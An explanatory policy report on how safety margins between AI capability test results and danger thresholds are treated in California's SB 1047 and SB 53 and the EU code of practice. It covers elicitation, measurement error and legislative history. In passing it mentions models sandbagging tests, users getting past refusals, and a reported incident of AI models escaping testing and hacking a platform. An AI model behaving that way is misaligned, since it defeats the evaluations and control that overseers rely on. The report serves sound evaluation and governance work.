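# Safety margins for AI capability tests in California's SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU code of practice

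## What a safety margin on a capability test is, and where the three texts stand

A capability test measures what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do in some area, such as finding flaws in software or planning laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. Developers run these tests to find out when a model becomes capable enough to need extra precautions. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a law or the developer's own policy requires those precautions. A safety margin is the gap the developer keeps between the test result and the threshold to allow for error in the test and changes after the test.

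Three texts from California and the European Union (EU) bear on such margins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, in September 2024. Its early drafts contained the phrase "reasonable margin for safety", but amendments removed it in June 2024, before the legislature passed the bill that August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lists ten matters that the framework must cover, but a margin is not among them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can handle many kinds of task, requires a margin from the companies that sign it but does not specify its size.

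### How a margin works

Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help an unskilled person break into computer networks. It collects 100 practical hacking tasks and decides, with advice from security experts, that a model that solves 60 of them would give such a person dangerous help, so it sets the threshold at 60. The new model solves 48. At face value, the model is 12 tasks below the threshold, and the developer can release it without special precautions.

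With a margin of 10 tasks, the developer would act at 50 instead of 60, and the model would still pass. With a margin of 15, the developer would act at 45, and the same score would fail. So a rule that calls for a margin without setting its size leaves much of the decision to whoever picks the number, usually the developer.

The score of 48 also depends on how the testers worded the prompts, which tools they gave the model, how long they let it work and how many attempts they allowed. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. The EU code's glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's online English text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines it as technical work that systematically enhances a model's abilities so that testers can measure the full range that someone could likely attain. By that definition, the right result for the hacking test is the score that a capable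 and determined user could reach, which may be well above the model's score on a first try.

### Why a score below the threshold is weak evidence

A high score is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. A model that solves 65 of 100 tasks can do those 65, provided its training data did not contain the answers. If it solves only 48, the other 52 may be beyond it, or the test may have failed to bring the ability out (under-elicitation). Even a correct score describes the model only as it was on the day of the test. A margin may have to cover random measurement error, under-elicitation, gains after the test, and the failure of mitigations (the measures a developer takes to lower the risk from a model).

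Random measurement error arises because the 100 tasks are a sample of all possible hacking tasks, and because a model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For a score of 48 out of 100, the standard error is about 5 percentage points and the 95% range is roughly 38% to 58%, just below the 60% threshold. If the developer had used only 25 tasks and the model had solved 12, the score would still be 48%, but the range would be 28% to 68%, and the developer could not tell a safe model from a dangerous one. With 400 tasks, the range shrinks to between 43% and 53%. Very similar tasks provide less information than the formula assumes, so the true range is often wider.

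Adding more tasks does not correct under-elicitation, which is testing that brings out less ability than the model has or could readily be given. If the testers forget to let the model run the code it writes, the mistake affects all 400 tasks and produces a narrow range around the wrong number. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and almost never stronger. The EU code's safety chapter mentions many things testers can adjust, including prompts, fine-tuning (further training on selected data), computing time during the test, and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and try again). It also warns of software bugs and of refusals, where a model declines a task it could do and the testers record a failure. A model may even detect that it is being tested and deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging.

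Gains after the test are a separate matter because the test itself may have been right. Suppose that six months after release a customer connects the model to a new library of hacking tools, and it now solves 62 of the 100 tasks. SB 1047 as passed would have covered this change under "post-training modification", which it defined as any means of modifying a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software. Whether the 14 extra tasks count as a later gain or as under-elicitation depends partly on timing. They count as under-elicitation if the library already existed when the developer ran the test, since a tester could have tried it. If the library did not exist yet, they are a later gain, because the developer could only have forecast it.

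Better testing reduces the part of the margin needed for under-elicitation, while the part that allows for later gains depends on how long the test result has to last. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can retest it every few months and restrict access if the score rises, so its margin only has to cover the time until the next test. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone can then download and run), it cannot take the copies back, and the margin has to cover whatever people may do with the model for years.

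The failure of mitigations matters most when a model is already over the threshold. Suppose a model solves 70 tasks. The developer trains it to refuse hacking requests, adds a filter that blocks suspicious outputs, and finds that outsiders can now get useful help on only 20. The case for release then depends on the refusals and the filter. Users may find wording that gets past the refusals, someone may remove them by fine-tuning, or a thief may copy the model and run it without the filter. A margin of 10 or 15 tasks on the original score doesn't help here, because the model has already passed the threshold. The developer instead needs a margin between the risk that remains after mitigations and the highest risk it would accept.

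Under the EU code, a signatory's safety margin has to account for problems such as under-elicitation, capability improvements after the assessment, and mitigations that people circumvent or disable. An appendix on treating a new model as no more dangerous than an older one explicitly addresses measurement error and calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin". Neither Californian text, in the version that reached the governor, gives a similar breakdown.

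### Status and coverage of the three texts

All three texts first filter models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The reasoning is that the models trained with the most compute are likely to be the most capable.

| Text | Status | Main coverage | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Passed August 2024, vetoed September 2024; never law | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | None as passed; "reasonable margin for safety" deleted in June 2024 |
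| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Framework duty: developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in annual revenue | Not in the list of framework contents |
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Published 10 July 2025; voluntary | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Required, with no size given |

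Senator Scott Wiener wrote both Californian bills. SB 1047 passed the Assembly on 28 August 2024 and the Senate a day later. It covered models that crossed both of its main limits, as well as models made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing figures by regulation, but not the dollar amounts. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom objected in his veto that the bill based strict standards on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was being used in a high-risk setting.

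SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the test of training cost with a test of company revenue. The act also counts computing used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications towards the total. A company that has trained a model of that size is a "frontier developer", and it becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to write, publish and follow a framework. A start-up with almost no income that spent $150 million on a training run above 10^26 operations would have had all of SB 1047's developer duties. Under SB 53 it has no framework duty, though it must still publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents. The catastrophic risks in SB 53 involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in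 property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a model must help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

The EU code is voluntary, and the binding law is the AI Act, whose Article 55 sets duties for the most advanced models. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, summarizes these duties as evaluating models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping models secure. They began to apply on 2 August 2025. The safety margin is not in that summary but in the code, which sets out one way to carry out the duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed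 that the code is an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance. CSET goes further and writes of a "presumption of conformity", but the Commission says only that signatories can show compliance by adhering to the code. Companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Californian texts. The independent experts who chaired the safety chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would come under it. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it. The chapter obliges signatories to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale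 cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include such manipulation.

### Who has signed the EU code

In September 2026, the Commission's list of signatories had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the margin. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, nor are the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. The list was longer at the start, and Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to join.

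Fewer companies have to set a margin than have signed the EU code, because its safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Several signatories are small or specialist firms that may have no such model.

### Changes during 2026

California's rules were still developing at the end of 2026. After OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

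On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on independent checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems, Xinhua reported, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. The law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts both among the session's most discussed bills. Nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to draft further safety rules, including one for an AI "kill switch". The order revived parts of SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024, as Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes SB 53 as a set of "baseline requirements". On 18 November his office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI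 safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such standards could eventually add a safety margin to Californian law without any change to SB 53.

The European Commission had begun using its powers under the AI Act to question developers. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how the two companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

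## Estimating how much capability a test has missed

A developer can calculate the random error in a test score from the number of tasks, but no similar formula exists for under-elicitation or for gains that come after the test. The developer has to estimate those, either by looking at how much earlier models improved with better elicitation or by testing its own model in several ways and seeing how much the score changes.

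### Compute-equivalent gain

An early attempt to put the gains from many techniques on one scale came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser, putting solved examples in the prompt, or having it write 100 answers and submit the best. The published results were hard to compare, since one paper might report extra points on a maths test and another on a general knowledge quiz. So they asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. They called the answer the compute-equivalent gain, and it takes four steps to calculate:

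1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*, without the technique.
2. Measure the score *q* of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach *q*.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

One of their cases involves a verifier, a second model that rates candidate solutions to maths problems. Training the verifier on human checks of every step, and not just on whether the final answer was right, raised the score by about 8 percentage points. Without that change, using a model with about 200 times the training compute raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

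Most of the papers had too little data for a fit like this, so Davidson and colleagues often gave only a lower bound. For example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and a verifier beat a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the verifier was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

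Most techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Training a model on human demonstrations and ratings had a gain of more than 3,900 when people judged how well it followed instructions, but no gain on many other language tests. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, so people with far smaller budgets than the developer's could add such gains after release.

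These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the papers they relied on may have favoured tests on which the technique did well. A gain can also look very large only because extra training compute does little on that test. One fit gave a figure of 1.2 million for a maths test, though they called some of the estimates in that set implausible. The measure can be meaningless for software that lets a model run code or browse the web, because no amount of training lets a model do either without such software. Davidson and colleagues also suspected that two techniques for the same task add less together than their separate gains suggest, but they had too little data to check.

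A developer setting a margin must also convert between units, because its threshold is a score and the gain is a multiple of training compute. On the maths test above, where 200 times the compute added 20 points, a fivefold gain is equivalent to about 6 points. On a test where the same increase in compute added 40 points, it would be equivalent to about 12. To make this conversion for a test of hacking or laboratory skills, the developer would need scores on that test from a family of models of different sizes.

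Davidson and colleagues recommended testing with the best techniques available, treating the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, and adding a "safety buffer", their term for a safety margin. They thought the buffer could be smaller if the developer monitored how customers used the model and could stop risky enhancements.

### Elicitation experiments on newer models

The most detailed recent measurements concern test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works on a task. Testers usually cap it in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. If the cap is too low, a model runs out of tokens on tasks it could have finished, and testers wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability.

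The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular each ran hacking tasks with much larger token caps than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, covers models released in or before November 2025. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and newer models gained more than older ones. A run at the 50 million cap cost about $10 on average, which almost any attacker could afford. AISI's illustration is a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a capability threshold.

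Other kinds of task gave different results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The models were three of Anthropic's Claude Opus models and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers raised the token budget and let the models submit many answers to the same task. In half the runs, they told the model after each submission whether its answer was right. They also calculated the effect of splitting the same budget into ten short attempts instead of one long one. The table gives the average gains in percentage points, except for the first HealthBench figure, which is in that benchmark's own points.

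| Benchmark | Usual token budget, then largest tested | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers | Gain from ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |
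| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |

The columns overlap, so a developer cannot add them up. A single experiment can also mislead. On HealthBench, a tester who only raised the token budget would have concluded that the models were at their limit, but ten short attempts raised the average from 50% to 78%. A task counts as a success in that figure if any of the ten attempts is good enough, so a user would need a way to tell which one. This is often easy in hacking, because an attack either works or fails, but it is much harder for someone with ten versions of a laboratory protocol. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and only 9 when they were not.

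The gains also varied widely between models. The average FrontierMath gain from a larger budget was 11.7 points, plus or minus 11.0, measured on only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout and regard their results as a conservative lower bound.

The gain from a larger budget also depends on the starting budget. The two software benchmarks barely moved in the table's third column because testers already give them millions of tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. AISI also expressed its hacking results as time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a given probability, here 80%. For the most capable models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50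 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

Specialized scaffolding made little difference in an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In February, METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Claude Code did not give Claude Opus 4.5 a statistically significant improvement in time horizon, and neither did Codex for GPT-5. Raising the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the horizon. METR did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI tuned for Codex, and it noted that companies build these products mainly for work with a human user, who is absent from METR's tasks.

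METR's 2024 result was very different. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain tasks. The results may differ because newer models need less help from scaffolding, or because METR's general scaffolds have caught up with the specialized ones, but the February experiment does not show which.

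None of these 2026 experiments fine-tuned a model, although several of the largest gains in Davidson and colleagues' survey came from fine-tuning. To estimate how much capability a test missed by not fine-tuning the model, a developer has to rely on results from 2023 or earlier, or run the experiment itself.

### Why past gains are a poor guide to a new model

The typical gain for earlier models may be the wrong margin for a developer's next one. It would probably be too small for test-time compute, because AISI found that newer models get more out of a larger budget. It might be too large for splitting the budget into ten short attempts, because McFadyen and colleagues found that the benefit of splitting shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks, and three of the six models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split. The right correction depends on which technique a future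 user will find, which the developer doesn't know.

A more basic problem is that tests saturate. Once a model solves nearly every task, better elicitation cannot raise its score much, so the measured gap shrinks towards zero whatever the true gap is. The longest task in AISI's set of short hacking tasks would take a person 12 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, so AISI could not put a tight upper limit on their time horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a similar example from METR's software tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer with a 24-hour threshold could not have told from that test whether the model had crossed it.

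Harder tasks would help, but they are slow to build and calibrate. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

Equal steps on a test's scale need not be equal steps in ability, even when models score well below the maximum. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks taking a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A rule such as "act at half the dangerous horizon" would give very different protection at different points on the scale.

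Test scores also don't measure harm directly. Most of these tests use tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing code that must run. Real attacks also take judgment about what to try and when to stop, and models are weaker at that. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that in METR's latest tests, staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. So a 10-point gain in a hacking test could mean a large rise in danger or hardly any. To tell which, the developer would need separate evidence, for example from trials in which novices attempt a realistic task with and without the model.

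### Building an estimate for one model

A developer can most easily start by repeating tests on its own model. It can run the same tasks at several token budgets, and then vary the prompts, tools and fine-tuning. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability, and the developer can extend the curve to the budget a well-funded attacker might use.

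Extrapolating the curve is risky. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that scores on simulated attacks rose steadily with the logarithm of test-time compute, with no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues later tested five models on the 32-step attack from that paper, and two leveled off. The older of the two seemed unable to get further, while the newer one was already completing most of the steps. The test setup can also flatten a curve, as HealthBench showed. If a model underperforms on purpose, more runs of the same kind may repeat the wrong answer.

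An outside team can catch what the developer's own testers overlooked. If it gets a higher score on the same tasks, the developer missed at least the difference. If it gets the same score, the developer learns less, because both teams may have used the same well-known methods. Outside teams depend on the information and model versions the developer gives them. For its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation. AISI received two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks, so a report based only on the older version would have been out of date almost at once.

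The developer can also retest its earlier models with today's tools and compare the results with their scores at release. This comes closest to measuring what a margin has to cover, because the difference includes both what the original testers missed and what people invented later. But it works only if new tools improve the next model about as much as they improved the old ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of capability began to rise faster around the time that reasoning models appeared in 2024. A record of retests that ended just before then would have been a poor basis for a forecast.

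Specialists' forecasts have also been wrong. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecast was much too low. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that capabilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America, METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, or nearly tripling every six.

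METR's rate measures progress across successive models, each of which may have had more training compute, better data and better methods than the last. A model already on the market gets only the improvements that people can add to it, so the rate is not a direct estimate of gains after release. Those gains could be much slower than METR's trend, or they could come all at once. On AISI's hacking tasks, horizons had been doubling about every 4.7 months at a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. The jump from 2 hours to 14 that came from a larger budget alone was equal to about 13 months of progress at that pace.

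The trend is also better established than any single model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, changed several assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times shifted individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A safety margin depends on the individual model's horizon, which is the less certain figure. METR's doubling time is more useful for deciding how soon to test the next model. If the current model is at a third of the threshold, a successor could reach it in about six months.

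## What SB 1047 required before and after its margin clause was deleted

Early drafts of SB 1047 would have made developers estimate how far a model's real ability might exceed its test results, and explain in writing how they had allowed for the difference. A developer whose model stayed below the danger level by a reasonable margin could skip most of the bill's duties. Without that margin, the developer could still train and release the model, but had to follow the bill's full safety rules and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk of mass harm remained.

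The last version of SB 1047 with a margin is the California Legislature's text of 5 June 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) reprinted that text, along with the amendments that removed the margin, in an analysis for its hearing on 18 June.

### The limited duty exemption

The margin was part of the limited duty exemption. A developer could claim this exemption for a covered model, which was one above the bill's thresholds for computing operations and training cost. The developer needed reasonable assurance that the model had no hazardous capability and would not "come close to possessing" one after allowing for a reasonable margin for safety and for post-training modifications. The bill defined reasonable assurance only as less than "full certainty or practical certainty".

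The bill defined a hazardous capability as the ability to enable one of the listed mass harms, such as a biological attack with mass casualties, in a way that would be significantly harder without such a model. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it. This was a high standard for elicitation, and the 2026 experiments with larger token budgets would not have met it on their own, because none of them fine-tuned a model. The bill put no limit on the time, money or computing the experts could use, so a developer could not tell from the text when it had tried hard enough to elicit a capability.

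Before training there is no model to test, so the bill let the developer rely on a comparison. It could claim the exemption if the new model would score lower than a reference model on every relevant benchmark and would have no greater general capability. The reference could be a model below the bill's size limits that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, or another model that already had the exemption. (The EU code has its own comparison route for similar models.)

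The comparison rule did not mention a margin, but it required each new model to score lower than its reference, so a chain of comparisons could not move gradually towards the threshold. The rule would have suited few developers, since not many would spend over $100 million on a model they expected to be weaker than an existing one. It also had a weakness that became visible only after AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget. A new model could therefore score below an older one under ordinary test conditions and overtake it when a user spent more on computing.

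The comparison rule also had a drafting fault, because it referred to benchmarks that were no longer in the bill's definition of a covered model. The California Legislature's text of 8 April had included benchmarks in that definition, which covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. By 5 June the definition used only computing operations and cost. The bill gave the Frontier Model Division, a state office it would have created, until 1 July 2026 to issue guidance on which benchmarks to use.

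A developer that claimed the exemption before training had to send the division a certificate, under penalty of perjury, explaining the basis for its claim. Perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest misjudgment of the margin would not have been a crime. A developer that had not claimed the exemption before training had to test the finished model and could claim it then, with a certificate that included the test methods and results. The developer could file this certificate up to 30 days after release, so the state might have seen the evidence for a margin only when the public was already using the model.

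### Mistaken claims

A developer might claim the exemption before training and then find that the finished model was more capable than expected. The bill treated the developer as compliant if it had made the error in good faith, reported it within 30 days of finishing training, and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties it had skipped. If training ended on 1 June, the developer had to report the error by 1 July, even if tests did not reveal the hazardous capability until 20 June. A developer that first discovered the capability in September was too late to qualify for this protection.

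The developer's position then depended on whether its claim had been reasonable. A claim was unreasonable if the developer had not taken account of foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its tests. A weakness was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release. The same applied if the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the federal standards agency), the Frontier Model Division, or any independent standards or testing body cited by either of them had identified it by then.

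Suppose a developer had tested its model in mid-2026 with a cap of 2 million tokens per task and missed an ability that appeared at 50 million. AISI had published evidence of this problem in March, but because AISI is not a developer, its finding would have counted only if NIST or the division had cited AISI. The same finding by a rival developer would have counted without any citation, even if the rival had not published it. A developer could therefore have been at fault for missing a weakness it had no way to read about.

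This rule partly served the purpose of a margin, because it required developers to allow for known flaws in their tests. It did little about undiscovered flaws, which are a large part of the reason for having a margin. The bill covered those only through the word "reasonable".

### Duties without the exemption

A developer without the exemption had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and follow official guidance and industry best practice. It also had to write a safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol had to name specific tests, and the specific results that would give reasonable assurance that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one. It also had to describe in detail:

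- how the tests incorporated fine-tuning and other modifications by outside experts trying to demonstrate hazardous capabilities
- how they incorporated the possibility of post-training modifications
- how they incorporated the reasonable margin for safety
- how they dealt with the possibility that the model itself could modify models or create another covered model.

Finally, the protocol needed enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

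For a safety margin, the most useful requirement on this list may be naming results in advance. A developer that has already seen a score of 48 can find reasons why 60 is the right threshold and 10 tasks a sufficient margin. If it has to commit before training, it chooses both numbers without knowing which ones will let the model pass. The developer had to send the protocol to the Frontier Model Division, so the state would have had a dated record of the choice. The developer could modify the protocol later, but it had to send the division the new version within 10 business days.

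A test separate from the margin decided whether a developer could release a model. The developer had to "refrain" from training or releasing the model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. With suitable mitigations, a developer could still release a model that failed the margin. The Assembly committee thought the release rule was weak, because "refrain" arguably meant only that a developer should try its best not to release a dangerous model.

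### How large was a "reasonable margin"?

An earlier revision weakened the bill but kept the margin phrase. The April text called the exemption a "positive safety determination" and required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. By June, the developer had to provide reasonable assurance instead. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* also notes this change. The April wording is stricter, because a small chance is still a possibility. A developer that saw a 3% chance of a hazardous capability would have struggled to exclude the possibility, but could plausibly have called 97% confidence reasonable assurance. Neither version gave a percentage, and both used the same undefined margin.

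The bill did not specify what the margin was measured in, how large it had to be, or where to measure it from, and a developer would have needed to know all three to apply the clause. In the hacking test example, the threshold is 60 tasks and the model scores 48. If the developer expects post-training modifications to add 6 tasks and chooses a margin of 5, the total is 59. The sentence can be read to mean that the model qualifies, because the total is still below 60 after both allowances, or that it fails, because 59 is "close" to 60 even after them. A developer could also have argued that the margin already covered later modifications and that it did not need to add the 6 tasks separately.

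The choice of unit could also have changed the answer. A margin of 10 percentage points, a factor of two in time horizon and a factor of five in training compute are all plausible, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same model. The bill required the Frontier Model Division, in preparing its guidance, to consider how much computing power had gone into models with and without hazardous capabilities, allowing for a reasonable margin. This was the bill's only hint about the unit, and it suggests a margin in computing operations. But the guidance concerned which models the bill covered and which could use the comparison route, so a developer that tested its model directly would still have had to choose its own unit.

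The threshold itself was also hard to find. A hazardous capability depended on consequences such as $500 million of damage, while a test score is a count of solved tasks. Without knowing which score corresponds to the threshold, a developer can't say how far its model is from it. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, warned in the spring that developers would find the $500 million figure extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing (cited in California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

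The June definition compared a model's help with what people could do without access to a covered model that did not qualify for the exemption. That baseline included help from exempt models, so each exemption could raise it for the next model. If an exempt model already gave an attacker some help, a slightly more capable model might add too little to count as significant, and so also qualify for the exemption. Over several generations, the total help could become large even though no single step was large. The ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk might not have stopped this, because it also depended on hazardous capabilities.

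Staff of the Senate committee had already complained in April that the word "reasonable" appeared in so many of the bill's definitions and standards that developers might not know how to interpret them. They wanted concrete benchmarks and standards, so that developers had clear direction and prosecutors could hold them to it. Senator Wiener, defending the bill's equally open references to outside guidance, said the field was changing too fast to specify everything in advance. That is a fair reason to leave out a number, because a margin written in 2024 for models working within a few million tokens would have been too small for AISI's tests at 50 million. It is a weaker reason to leave out the unit and the starting point, which the bill could have specified without setting the margin's size.

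### Why the committee abolished the exemption

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the exemption a "catch-22". It argued that developers have to train a model before they can test it, yet the bill required them to determine before training whether the model qualified for the exemption. The Chamber concluded that the bill "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether".

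That conclusion was wrong. Opponents had made the same argument in April, and the staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee had answered it. The bill only required a developer to determine, before training, whether it could make the safety finding. The staff expected that most developers could not, but those developers could still train once they had the required protections in place. By June even the determination was optional, and a developer could try again to make the finding once the model was finished. The Chamber had a better case on the narrower point that the exemption was very hard to claim at the stage where it would have saved the most work.

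The Assembly committee nevertheless sided with the Chamber on this objection. It found the requirement to assess a model "before it exists" confusing and agreed that it put developers in an impossible position. The committee also saw a reason for stricter rules. The bill rested on the idea that models above a certain computing threshold are inherently risky, so exempting some of them entirely made little sense. Under the committee's amendments, every developer of a covered model had to set up a governance programme and carry out a basic risk assessment.

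Neither reason was an objection to safety margins. The first concerned the timing of a claim, and the committee could have addressed it by allowing claims only after training. The second was a reason to end the exemption, but the committee could still have kept the margin in the rules for protocols, where it also appeared. The committee removed it from those rules when it rewrote the bill around the risk of "causing or enabling a critical harm" and dropped the term "hazardous capability". It described this as a simplification and, in its analysis, gave no separate reason for deleting the margin.

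At the hearing, Wiener accepted the amendments, including "the removal of limited duty exemption", according to a transcript published by CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation. The committee approved the amended bill 8 to 0 on 18 June. The Assembly made the amendments on 20 June, according to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy. The version that went to the governor contained neither the exemption nor the margin.

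The amendments therefore made the bill stricter in one way and looser in another. A developer could no longer avoid nearly all its duties by making one favourable judgment about its own model. But no developer had to record how large a gap it had left between its test results and the level it considered dangerous.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The bill kept its reasonable assurance standard for about two months after the margin clause was deleted. In July, when the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) summarised the bill, developers still needed a protocol that gave reasonable assurance before they began training. The August amendments replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care. The table compares the main stages.

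| | 5 June text | Committee's June amendments | Bill as passed in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for models shown to be safe | Yes | No | No |
| Standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Subject of the tests | Hazardous capability, or coming close to one | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Safety margin | "Reasonable", explained in the protocol | None | None |
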